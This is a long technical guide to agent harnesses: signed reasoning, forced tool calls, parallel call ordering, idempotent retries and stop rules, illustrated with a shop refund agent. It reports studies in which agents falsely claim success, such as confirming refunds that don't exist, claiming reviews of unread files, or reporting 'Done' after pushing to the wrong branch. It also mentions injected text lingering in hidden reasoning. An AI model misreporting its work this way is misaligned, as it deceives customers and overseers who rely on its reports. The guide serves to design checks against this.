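Strict checks can also fail when the harness works correctly. In January 2026, Anthropic warned developers not to mix traffic between cloud platforms while it fixed a fault that produced invalid-signature errors (*Elevated errors*, 2026).

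### What an intact block proves

A valid signature shows that the reasoning came back unaltered, and Anthropic's newer check shows that the text before it is unchanged too. Neither tests whether the reasoning is correct, so if the model had overlooked the earlier $10.00 refund, its mistaken reasoning would pass both.

A mistake in the reasoning can lead directly to a wrong action. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B reasoning written for a history in which a locked file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, but it never did so with its own reasoning. A signature on the reasoning would prevent that kind of swap. But in the earlier test with outdated notes, all 21 of the model's unsafe moves followed its own mistaken conclusion that the file was unlocked, and that reasoning would have passed a signature check.

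The swapped reasoning clearly influenced the model's actions in that experiment, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always give the real cause of what it does. Mouseli and Moayedi cite several studies in which it didn't. People reading Claude's logs have even less to go on, because they see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it.

A request can succeed even if the model didn't see its earlier reasoning. When a conversation moves to a Claude model that can't read a reasoning block, Anthropic's API drops the block and reports this only if the developer has switched on a beta feature. Google accepts a dummy signature so that developers can add a tool call the model didn't write, though Google Cloud describes this as a last resort because it harms performance.

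Encrypted reasoning can also preserve text that the harness was supposed to remove. If a courier's note contains a hidden instruction and the model discusses it in its reasoning, deleting the note leaves that discussion in place, where the developer can't inspect it. Anthropic therefore advises deleting every thinking block after injected text or a secret first appears.

### Prefilled replies and forced tool calls

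Callers used to have two ways to control how a reply began. They could prefill it by writing its opening words for the model to continue. Prefilling an opening brace, for example, made the rest likely to be JSON. They could also force a tool call by setting `tool_choice` to a specific tool, or to "any" to let the model pick the tool.

Both methods once forced a tool call by prefilling the reply. Anthropic explained in 2025 that this prevented the model from writing any reasoning text first, even if the prompt asked for it, but said its tests suggested this shouldn't reduce performance.

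Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 return an error for both prefilled replies and forced tool calls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* shows that this change came in stages, since Claude Opus 5 already restricted prefilled replies but still accepted forced calls. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reject forced calls, while Anthropic says Haiku 5.5 still accepts them.

Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that forced calls are refused because these models are built to reason before they act, and forcing a call leaves them no chance to do so. They would instead reason inside the call's arguments, which makes the arguments worse. In the kettle task, the model would have to state an amount in a forced refund call before working out what the shop still owed.

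Anthropic publishes no measurements to support this, but Mouseli and Moayedi's experiment provides some. In their condition without reasoning, the prompt ended with "CMD:", so the model had to write its command immediately, much as it would after a prefill. Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 22.8% in that condition and at most 2.3% when it reasoned first. Skipping reasoning may harm much larger models less, and Anthropic's 2025 statement may have been accurate for the models of the time.

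Callers have lost the guarantee that a forced tool call provided. A shop that wanted a record of every complaint could force the model to call `log_complaint`. Anthropic now recommends naming the tool in the prompt or, if the application requires the call, in a system message after the customer's latest message. It says that Fable 5.1 follows such instructions reliably, but doesn't give a rate. A strict schema still controls the form of any call the model makes, but doesn't ensure that it makes one.

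The harness can recover most of what the shop needs. It can check each response for the required call, repeat the request if the call is missing, and alert a person after a second failure. It can also block `refund_order` until `log_complaint` has run, so that no refund goes out without a record. If the harness has the arguments, as it does when a customer enters an order number in a form, it can run the tool itself. These checks take more code and sometimes an extra request, but a forced call guaranteed only that the model would call the tool, not that the arguments would be correct.

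Callers who forced a tool call only to get data in a fixed format lose less, because Anthropic's JSON output setting also provides that. Customers who manage their own encryption keys can't use that setting or strict schemas with Fable 5.2, so their harness has to validate the data. Callers can still forbid tool calls on all these models by setting `tool_choice` to "none". This would suit a step like writing the memory summary, where JetBrains' agent kept making another tool call instead.

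## Running several tool calls at once

A model that makes one call at a time can change its plan after each result. It gives up that chance when it writes several calls in one step, because it then chooses every argument before it sees any result. These are called parallel calls. If h is the history, aᵢ is the i-th call and rᵢ is its result, the model draws each call from one of these distributions:

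one call per step: p(aᵢ | h, a₁, r₁ … aᵢ₋₁, rᵢ₋₁)
parallel calls: p(aᵢ | h, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

"Parallel" describes how the model writes the calls. The harness can still run them one after another, but the arguments stay as the model first wrote them.

*W&D* (2026) gives two reasons to accept this limit. The agent needs fewer calls to the model, which saves tokens and time, and the tools' waiting times overlap. If a customer asks where three orders are, the model can write all three lookups at once because none needs another's result.

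### Errors from choosing arguments too early

Suppose the customer wants a replacement kettle sent to a new address. One tool creates the replacement and returns its order number, and another sets the address for a given order number. If the model writes both calls in one step, it has to guess the number. A strict schema accepts any whole number, so a wrong guess could change the address on a stranger's order. The harness can catch many of these guesses by rejecting any order number that hasn't already appeared in the conversation.

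Tool calls sent together can fail because of timing alone, even when the model has every argument it needs. For example, an update to a return fails if it reaches the database before the call that creates the return. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) count dependencies in which one call needs either another's output or a change the other makes. Of the 50,011 tools they collected, 33,020 had at least one such link to another tool. Language models labelled the links, and about 70% of them are orderings that help but aren't essential.

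Two calls can also write to the same place. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) describes a tool that empties a file and then writes to it as two separate operations. If an older call pauses between them, the file can end up with a mixture of both values:

```
older call    empties the file
newer call    empties the file, writes "replacement"
older call    resumes, writes "refund" at the start of the file
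file now      "refundement"
```

Two calls that conflict can both report success, so the model has no reason to check for a problem. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found conflicts in 90 of 100 runs where several agents shared stored data, and in none of 500 runs where they didn't. The conflicts disappeared when software put the operations in sequence. The transcripts showed no sign of the conflicts, so a harness needs to log when each call started and finished, as well as what it returned.

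The most damaging mistake is to act in the same step as the check that should come first. If the customer says the kettle cost $45.00, the model might request the lookup and a $45.00 refund together. The harness's own price check may not help, because the price it compares the refund with hasn't arrived yet. The harness should reject any refund for which it has no price. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that, on tasks written to invite this mistake, GPT-4o put a consequential call in the same step as lookups 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4% of the time, but the pattern was rare on ordinary benchmark tasks.

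### How well models handle parallel calls

Most models cope well when the calls are independent. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 32 requests that each needed 7 to 48 independent calls. Ten models got every request right, but GPT-5 got only 71.9% right. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the ten, began to drop calls when a request needed more than about 70, so a harness should split very large jobs. Small models can struggle with far fewer calls. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model failed 29 of 30 tests of parallel calling, almost always because it made one call where the test required two.

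Calls that depend on the results of other calls are harder to get right. In *CostBench* (2025), the most common type of failed call was one made before its inputs were ready, even though the prompt gave the correct order. These failures also occurred outside parallel calls, so they show a general weakness in tracking dependencies.

Models also have trouble repairing a group of calls that has gone wrong. *ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) presents 10,626 cases in which an agent receives a plan with parallel branches, the results so far and at least one error. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69 out of 100 for the quality of its diagnosis and repair on the easier cases, though its plans eventually completed 95% of the tasks. The gap arises partly because an agent can waste work and still complete the task. In one case, a call returned nothing because an argument had the wrong type.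 The agent wrongly traced the failure to an earlier call and restarted the whole job, which took 18 rounds instead of 6.

Timing errors were also harder to diagnose than wrong arguments. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84 for diagnosing wrong arguments and 71 for diagnosing errors in what ran in parallel. One language model simulated the tools and another did most of the scoring. The scoring model matched human graders about 81% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

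### A return, a courier and an email

Suppose the shop wants the cracked kettle back. The agent has to open a return for order 7315, book a courier for Friday and email the customer about the collection. All three calls use the order number, so the model can write them in one step without guessing an identifier.

If the harness starts them together, they can take effect in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders.

| Order in which the calls take effect | Result |
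|---|---|
| open, book, email | Everything works |
| open, email, book | The email goes out early and is false if the booking fails |
| email, open, book | The email goes out early and is false if the booking fails |
| book, open, email | The booking fails because no return exists, and the email is false |
| book, email, open | The booking fails because no return exists, and the email is false |
| email, book, open | The booking fails because no return exists, and the email is false |

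Only one order is safe, and five calls would have 120 possible orders. The orders aren't equally likely. If opening a return takes two seconds and booking a courier takes one, the booking will usually arrive too early. A test database that opens returns instantly could hide the problem until the agent goes live.

Now suppose each call to the model takes m = 3 seconds, and the tools take 2, 1 and 1 seconds. The customer waits for the calls, the tools and a final reply:

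| Arrangement | Waiting time | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 2m + slowest tool | 8 seconds |
| One step, tools run in order | 2m + sum of tools | 10 seconds |
| One call per step | 4m + sum of tools | 16 seconds |

Running the tools in order adds two seconds but still saves six compared with one call per step, because most of the saving comes from calling the model less often. These totals ignore the extra time the model needs to write three calls instead of one. Ten page fetches of 4 seconds each would take 10 seconds if run together, 46 if run in order, and 73 with one call per step, so slow lookups benefit much more from running together.

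Suppose the harness runs the calls in order and the courier is full on Friday:

```
call c1      open_return, order 7315
call c2      book_courier, order 7315, Friday
call c3      email_customer, order 7315, "We'll collect it on Friday."
result c1    return opened
result c2    error: no courier on Friday, next free day is Monday
result c3    error: not executed, because book_courier failed
```

The model can now book Monday and write a correct email. If the harness had started all three calls together, the last line would have been "sent", and the agent would have to write to the customer again. Restoring an earlier state of the agent wouldn't help because, as *Atomix* (2026) points out, that resets the agent's memory but doesn't recall an email. It proposes holding a tool's effects until they can safely become permanent. The shop could do this by queuing emails until every other call in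 the group has succeeded.

### Running calls together, in order or one per step

According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the API sets no execution order, so the harness has to choose one.

| Choice | Suitable tools | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Run together | Searches, lookups and file reads | Many calls at once can overload a service |
| Run in order, stop at the first failure | File edits, bookings and other writes whose arguments the model already knows | A result can stop later calls but can't correct their arguments |
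| Allow one call per step | Refunds, deletions and calls that need an earlier result | The longest wait and the most tokens |

A developer can limit Claude to one call per step by setting `disable_parallel_tool_use` to true inside `tool_choice`. Anthropic also suggests telling the model to batch only independent calls, but this relies on learned behaviour, and the model has to judge which calls are independent.

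A harness that allows parallel calls can decide whether to run a group together or in order based on what the tools do. *Sema Code* (2026) runs the calls together if they all only read, and in order if any of them writes. *Agentao* (2026) runs calls to the same tool in order, which wouldn't protect the shop's return because opening the return and booking the courier use different tools.

*MuninAI* (2026) runs tools in parallel unless a developer has flagged them, and 11 of its 45 tools are flagged. It argues that a forgotten flag will show up in testing as a duplicate or lost update, whereas if tools ran in parallel only when marked safe, a forgotten mark would just slow the system and nobody would notice. Its approach may suit a research assistant whose unflagged tools are read-only or safe to repeat. A shop should use the opposite rule, because testing may miss a timing error that could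 cost money later.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, propose a finer rule. Each tool declares which resources it reads (R) and writes (W). Two calls i and j can run together only if neither writes anything the other uses:

Wᵢ ∩ (Rⱼ ∪ Wⱼ) = ∅ and Wⱼ ∩ Rᵢ = ∅

Opening the return and booking its courier both write to the record for order 7315, so this rule stops them from running at the same time. It would still let the email run alongside the booking unless the developer had declared that the email tool reads that record, because only the wording of the message depends on the booking. Kovalenko and Redchych also class sending an email as destructive, because nobody can take it back, and require the user to confirm it first.

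Calls that pass the rule may still run out of memory or exceed a service's rate limit when they run together. *PeakBench* (2026) shows a workflow in which running all the calls at once was fast but exceeded the available resources. A schedule based on each tool's measured load stayed within those resources and was still faster than running the calls one after another. Simply capping the number of calls that run at once gives some of the same protection.

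Some harnesses let a later call refer to an earlier result. In Kovalenko and Redchych's format, the model can write `$1.id` as an argument, and the harness fills in the identifier once call 1 has returned it. The model no longer has to guess the replacement's order number, but it still can't react to what comes back. If it requested a refund of `$1.paid`, the harness would refund the full $38.00 even if the lookup showed that the shop had already refunded $10.00.

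For its computer use and browser tools, Anthropic requires the second arrangement in the table, running calls in order and stopping at the first failure, because all the calls share one screen. If a click fails to open the address box, the text typed next could go into whichever box is active. For each tool, Anthropic also specifies the exact text to return for calls the harness skipped.

### Results for calls that didn't run

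Every call needs a result, even one the harness never ran. For a skipped call, Anthropic recommends setting the `is_error` field to true and adding a short explanation, such as "Not executed: the preceding write_file call failed." The explanation matters because the model can safely repeat a call that never ran, but if a call might have finished, the model should check before repeating it.

A call may also not run because someone stopped it. *Sema Code* adds placeholder results for pending calls when a user interrupts, which prevents errors on the next request. *Agentao* does the same for denied calls and tells the model not to attempt the denied action another way. Clear wording is especially useful in these results because Claude has reportedly invented output after cancelled calls.

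When the harness runs calls together and one fails because its prerequisite wasn't ready, Anthropic advises returning the tool's own error. Claude will then reissue the call at the next step. Reissuing works for the courier booking, but it can't undo an email that has already gone out.

### Retrying a refund without paying twice

A timeout can create overlapping writes even when the harness allows only one call per step. For example, a payment system may still be processing a refund after the harness has stopped waiting. If the agent tries again, two refund requests are running at once.

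An idempotency key prevents the second payment. The key is a label for one intended action, and the payment system stores it with the outcome. When a request arrives with a key it has seen before, the system returns the stored outcome and pays nothing:

```
call c2      refund_order, order 7315, 38.00, key refund-7315-a
result c2    error: timed out, outcome unknown
call c3      refund_order, order 7315, 38.00, key refund-7315-a
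result c3    accepted, $38.00 paid (one payment in total)
```

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents recover from such failures across 25,930 runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents used six simulated services for actions such as charging cards, sending emails and publishing posts, and a ledger recorded every action that took effect. When an action had succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. They often checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the original request went through as well. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplication rate of the nine models in this case, at 25%.

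Four of the models also ran with services that accepted a key on every write that would do harm if repeated, and their duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs without any change to the harness. In tests with slow requests, 432 retries reused the original key and none caused a duplicate. Two retries used a new key, one of them made by adding "-retry1" to the old key, and both caused duplicates. The harness should therefore create the key itself, save it before sending the request and replace any key the model supplies on a retry.

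*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from chosen fields of the call and stores it for 24 hours by default. If a model writes the same call again, it gets the same key. But if the fields were only the order number and the amount, two genuine $5.00 refunds on one order within 24 hours would count as one. Adding a complaint number to the fields would distinguish them.

Other remedies in Li's study helped less or did harm. When client software retried failed requests without telling the model, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether an action took effect before repeating it. Li found that this barely helped strong models, which already made the check themselves. A more elaborate version made GPT-6 Sol perform worse when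 requests were slow. The model was told that the wrapper would check before any retry, so it asked a human for help less often, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

A batch of writes can also fail halfway. When a batch timed out after its first half had taken effect, agents duplicated some of the work in 25% of runs. This never happened when the batch had a key that let it resume where it stopped. Developers can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they caused one.

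### Why all results belong in one message

With Anthropic's API, tool results travel in a user message. A harness that runs three lookups might naturally add a new message as each one finishes:

```
Wrong    assistant: c1, c2, c3    user: r1    user: r2    user: r3
Right    assistant: c1, c2, c3    user: r1, r2, r3
```

Anthropic warns that returning tool results in separate messages "teaches" Claude to avoid parallel calls, and says this is the most common reason Claude stops making them. Claude is probably copying the pattern in the conversation, since a history with one result per message looks like a history of calls made one at a time. The model's weights don't change. Anthropic publishes no measurements of the effect.

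The agent gets slower when this happens, but nothing fails. In a log, calls per step drift towards one, even for requests that need several independent lookups. Anthropic suggests tracking the average number of tool calls in messages that contain any, which should be above 1 if parallel calling works. The harness can still run the lookups at the same time, but it should wait for all of them to finish before it sends the results.

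Some developers add a batch tool, which only holds a list of other calls. Anthropic's *Encouraging parallel tool calls with a batch tool* (2025) demonstrates this but describes it as optional. In its recorded run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not use the batch tool and made two ordinary parallel calls instead. The sample code also joins all the results into one string under one identifier, so the harness can't set the error field for a single failed call.

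### When a server-run tool waits for the harness

Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search, while the harness runs the shop's own tools. When Claude calls both kinds in one step, Anthropic holds back the server-run tool and returns the response with the stop reason `tool_use`, so that the harness can run its tools first. The only sign of the pending call is a `server_tool_use` block with no result.

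The harness should add the response to the history unchanged, return results only for its own calls, and send the same list of tools as before. The API then runs the search, and Claude continues its turn. Normally the harness must answer every call, so code that fills in an error for any unanswered call has to skip the ones the API runs.

The request fails if the harness leaves out one of its own results, removes the search tool from the list, or adds text before or after the results. Text after the results would end Claude's turn while the search was still pending. If the customer sends a message in the meantime, the harness has to hold it until a response arrives with a stop reason other than `tool_use` or `pause_turn`. The `pause_turn` stop reason marks a pause in a long series of server-run calls.

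The arrangement also fixes the order of execution. If Claude searches for a safety recall on the kettle and issues a refund in the same step, the refund runs first, even if Claude wrote the search first. A shop that wants the search result to inform the refund has to keep the two calls in separate steps. The harness can enforce this by returning "Not executed: wait for the search result" whenever a refund is in the same step as a search.

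## Deciding when the task is finished

Once the tool results are in, code called the stop rule determines whether the harness calls the model again or gives control back to the customer. If it stops too early, the customer waits for a courier that nobody booked, and if it stops too late, the agent wastes money and may repeat work.

Take the return of the cracked kettle, where the agent has to open a return, book a courier and email the customer. Suppose it opens the return and then writes:

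```
I've opened your return. Next I'll book the courier.
```

This response contains no tool call, so the most common stop rule ends the turn here. Only one of the three jobs is done, but the log shows a normal ending.

### Five ways to end a turn

| Stop rule | What the model must get right | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | Keep calling tools until the work is done, then stop | A progress update ends the turn, or needless calls prolong it |
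| A completion tool | Call the tool when the work is done and not before | A false "done", or a loop because the call never comes |
| A status marker in the text | Write the right marker, in the right form and place | A false "done", or a missing marker that the harness misreads |
| A limit on steps, time or cost | Nothing | The limit cuts off good work or lets bad work use up the budget |
| A check of the outside world | The work itself | None from the model's report, but a weak check passes unfinished work |

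A limit works whatever the model writes, but it doesn't show whether the task is finished. The harness can determine that by checking the outside world. For the kettle, it would look in the shop's systems for an open return, a courier booking and a sent email. But a developer has to write such a check for each kind of task.

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 agent frameworks and found that 13 normally rely on a signal from the model to end a run. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits stop when a response has no tool calls. Hugging Face's smolagents requires a call to a tool named `final_answer`. CAMEL checks messages for the text "CAMEL_TASK_DONE", so a model that wrote "I can't say CAMEL_TASK_DONE yet" would end its own task. Three frameworks (LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify and Semantic Kernel) leave the decision to code, and CrewAI's documentation didn't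 specify how a run normally ends. Wang and colleagues picked well-known frameworks instead of drawing a sample, so the count doesn't show how common the practice is overall.

They also read the source code of five deployed products, and all five check tool calls. Two of them, the voice-agent programs Pipecat and LiveKit Agents, don't ask the model for a reply after a tool returns nothing. A shop tool that cancels a courier and returns an empty value could therefore leave the caller in silence, so it should return a word such as "cancelled". OpenHands, a coding agent, gives any reply with text and no tool call the status "finished", although it has a separate status for a stuck agent. It would record the half-done kettle return as completed.

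### What Anthropic's stop reasons leave open

A stop reason describes one response, not the whole task. In Anthropic's API, `end_turn` means that the model finished its reply, so a model asked to book a courier can return `end_turn` before it has booked one.

| Stop reason | What happened | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model closed its reply | Check that the reply isn't empty, then check the task |
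| `tool_use` | The model called a tool that the harness runs | Run it and continue |
| `pause_turn` | Anthropic's servers paused a series of their own tool calls | Send the response back and continue |
| `refusal` | Claude declined to respond | Try another model or tell the person |
| `max_tokens`, `model_context_window_exceeded` | A length limit cut the output off | Treat the work as unfinished |
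| `stop_sequence` | The output matched one of the developer's stop strings | Check which string matched |

A refusal arrives as a successful response with HTTP status 200, so code that checks only for errors will miss it. In a streamed response, the stop reason is set only in a later event, so a harness that reads it too early gets an empty value.

An `end_turn` reply can also be empty. One cause is the pattern copying that starts when the harness adds text after each tool result. Another, according to Anthropic, is that the harness sends a completed response back with nothing added. Claude has already ended its turn, so it ends it again, and repeating the request doesn't help. The harness should first remove the extra text and add a new user message, such as "Please continue", only if empty replies continue. Anthropic calls that message a last resort, and it puts more of the harness's words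 under the user's label.

A paused turn is easier to mistake for a finished one. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the result of a server-run tool comes right after its call, in the same assistant message. By default, the API runs up to 10 rounds of these calls per request. If it reaches that limit, it returns what it has with the stop reason `pause_turn`. The harness should send that response back unchanged, with the same tools and no new user message. If the tools ran in a container (a temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers), the harness must also return the container's identifier, or the next request will start a new container without the earlier files.

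Version 0.79.0 of Anthropic's own Python library contained this mistake, as carlymr describes in *Tool runner exits early when response contains only server tool use blocks*. The agent's task was to search for a brownie recipe and save it to a file. The library's ready-made loop continued only if the response contained a call to one of the developer's own tools. A paused response contained only a call to Anthropic's web search, so the loop exited before the search had finished and the agent didn't save a recipe.

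The sample code in Anthropic's documentation for paused turns sends at most five requests. If the turn is still paused after that, the function returns the paused response, so the calling code has to check the stop reason again.

### Testing whether models know how far along they are

Any stop rule based on the model's output relies on the model being able to tell whether work remains. Wang and colleagues tested this ability on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a simulated customer. They told the agent to end each message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or complete. To find the correct tag for each message, they replayed the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and checked its state. The state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or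 ready to act, so they accepted either tag until the state first changed.

Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four wrote the tag in at most 10.1% of the messages that needed one, while the other seven did so in at least 93.2%. The results for four generations of OpenAI models show how the errors moved:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
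| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

Wrong tags in the middle of a task usually named a stage that had already passed. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 10–18% of these wrong tags marked the task as complete, which is the only kind of wrong tag that would make a harness stop too early.

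GPT-6 Astra made the opposite error, reporting unfinished work on tasks that were complete. It did so at all 18 checkpoints where it had correctly handed the customer to a human, and at all 42 where the problem was fixed but the customer hadn't yet said so. Its 65 correct reports all came from the remaining 75 checkpoints. GPT-6 Astra may have taken "complete" to mean that the customer was satisfied, which is a sensible reading. But Wang and colleagues used keywords to detect the customer's confirmation, and they say this pattern can't establish the cause. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate mid-task (94.7% and 74.1%) than at completion (about 64% each).

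The figures for GPT-6 Astra also depend on how the software reads the tag. The model wrapped every reply in JSON, so the study's strict parser found no valid tags, and a harness using that parser would have recorded no reports from the model. The table gives the scores for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra after this wrapper was removed.

### Scripted tests of the same skill

The researchers couldn't choose where the agent would have to report in natural conversations, so they built StageIF, which has 12 scripted scenarios about scheduling and customer support. In one, a user wants to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The script supplies the conversation up to a chosen point, such as just after the move, and the model writes the next response. Code determines the correct tag before anyone reads that response.

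Six of the seven models in the main test reported correctly more often once the task was complete, by 29.4 to 89.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 showed no clear difference. Qwen3.5-35B was the most extreme, with 97.9% of its reports correct at the end but 2.9% correct after the first of two steps. Here most failures were missing tags or tool calls made in place of a report, and few were wrong tags. A model that notifies the participants instead of reporting that it still has to notify them has broken the reporting rule, but it may still be tracking its progress correctly.

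Reminders and hints about the true stage didn't close the gap. Models did better with a less demanding instruction, which was to write a marker only in the final reply of the whole task. Nine models included the marker in that reply 99.0% of the time, but this figure doesn't show whether they also wrote it in earlier replies.

Models were more likely to report an unfinished task as complete when the harness removed a tool they needed. When one step remained, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for that step and added a field saying that another system would handle it. Across nine models, the share of responses that called the task complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step had still not been done. The models may have meant that nothing remained for them to do, which was true. A follow-up tested the two changes separately on eight models, and removing the tool increased false completion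 in all eight.

A harness that withholds the refund tool until a person approves the refund should also keep its own list of pending steps. Otherwise, the agent may tell the customer that everything is done while the refund is still waiting for approval.

Asking the model again doesn't correct a false report. When Wang and colleagues put the same question to six models that had wrongly reported completion, all 820 answers repeated the error. A direct question did recover many missing tags, so a harness that relies on tags can ask once when the tag is absent, but it shouldn't use the answer to verify that the task is finished.

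### What each stop rule cost in completed tasks

Wang and colleagues then ran eight models through the 12 scenarios from start to finish, six times each, under different stop rules. The marker version ended the session when the model reported completion or when a reply had no marker. The code-controlled versions checked the state of the simulated environment and prompted the model to continue while work remained.

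| Stop rule | Tasks completed | Ended by a missing marker | Ended by a false "complete" | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker in the text | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| Reply without a tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Code, told to continue | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Code, told to continue and use defaults | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

A session stalled when the model spoke instead of acting and the simulated user had nothing to add, much like "Next I'll book the courier." The two code-controlled versions differed only in whether the harness told the model to fill any gaps with default values, and that permission was worth 40.3 points. Checking the real state stopped the harness from ending early, but the model still needed to hear how to get unstuck. (A shop should be careful with such permission, since an agent could choose a default refund amount.)

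The marker version's completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower than that of the version that stopped when the model called no tool. As Wang and colleagues point out, this comparison doesn't isolate the stop rule, because only the marker version had the extra reporting instructions. The result also depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.5-35B, which completed 2 of 72 tasks with the marker and 51 without it. Without that model, the gap is about 5 points. Another Qwen model did 25 points better with the marker. Fewer tasks would probably fail if the marker version prompted the model again instead of ending the session.

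The paper lists other limits on what its design can show. In the scripted tests, the stage, the length of the conversation and the available actions change together, so the results can't identify which one makes reports worse. These tests also don't show what a model internally represents, and the losses in the last experiment aren't evidence that wrong tags caused failures on τ²-bench. Each result applies to a model with particular settings, so the paper rejects any use of its figures as a ranking. The results give good support to its modest conclusion that, where code can read the state of the task, a progress report shouldn't be the only basis for deciding when to stop.

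### False claims of success

An agent without tags or markers still tells the customer how the task went. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared these closing messages with the recorded outcomes of 9,876 runs on τ²-bench. In the airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the runs that failed. A typical message confirmed a refund that didn't exist in the database. These false claims occurred in about 6% of all runs.

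In telecom tasks, agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. The simulated customer could independently check the state of the service, and Advani suggests that this discouraged false claims. The evidence is limited because only one domain allowed such checks, and it had only 15 false claims.

The rate also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had, so a model that reasons more doesn't necessarily verify more.

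A developer might have a second model read the log and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help, because they tended to believe confident closing messages. Bi, Gao and colleagues also found that models read failure logs poorly without help in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026). The best model they tried, GPT-5.1, had 18.15% accuracy on their tests of failure diagnosis.

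A simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72% of the false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the flagged runs were false alarms, and a classifier trained on airline tasks worked poorly on retail ones. This kind of classifier can therefore choose runs for a person to review, but it can't decide when an agent should stop.

In Advani's second set of tasks, which used simulated personal apps, failed agents that claimed success had often made a series of lookups and changed nothing. This pattern suggests a simpler test. If the customer asked for a refund and no refund call succeeded, the harness can reject a claim of success without interpreting the agent's message.

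Checking that the agent did something isn't enough, though. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". It had pushed to a branch in the main repository, but the pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch somewhere else. In *DeployBench* (2026), which asks agents to get research software running, the agents chose to stop in 102 of 181 failed runs, and in 60 of those they reported success. Many had run a real check first, but on the wrong target or with a weaker test than the benchmark's. The stopping condition should therefore come from the task, and the agent shouldn't be free to choose an easier one.

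A harness that logs every file the agent opens can also detect missing work by comparing that log with the list of required files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Most of those runs ended with a misleading report that either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

Agents' admissions of failure are more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and all of them claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion did. A harness can reasonably accept "I couldn't book the courier" without checking it, and check only claims of success such as "The courier is booked".

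### Carrying on after the work is done

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in simulated houses, where a model saw through a robot's camera and had to finish each task with a report. The study scored the state of the house separately from the report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 both achieved the goal and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, while InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL3.5-38B achieved the goal, it never reported and mostly kept moving around until it ran out of steps.

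Other models reported success too readily. Across the ten models in the main analysis, 65–88% of false claims of success came when the model had made no progress. Correct reports usually came within two steps of reaching the goal, so waiting longer wouldn't have prevented many of the missed reports.

Reducing false reports can increase missing ones. When Chen and colleagues told the models whether an object was out of reach or a path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but the share of episodes with no report rose by 8.5. The share of episodes it both completed and reported correctly rose by only 0.9 points. These models normally received no confirmation that an action had worked. A shop agent gets a tool result, so its error rates may be quite different. Requiring a report may also have caused some errors that a plain stop button wouldn't.

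Bi and colleagues distinguish between continuing past the end of a task and repeating earlier steps without a reason. In a log, a shop agent that emails the customer and then looks up the order three more times has missed the end, while one that keeps looking up the order before sending anything is in a loop. An explicit record of completion helps but doesn't always prevent repeated work. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), agents took over tasks in which an address update was already complete. They repeated the update in 2 of 114 runs, even though their notes listed it as done.

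Users complain more often about agents that won't stop than about those that stop early. In the reports that *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected, 15.4% described an agent that kept running without useful progress and 4.5% described one that stopped before the task was complete. This may be because people notice a runaway agent sooner, since an agent that stops early often reports that nothing is wrong.

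### Loops without a limit

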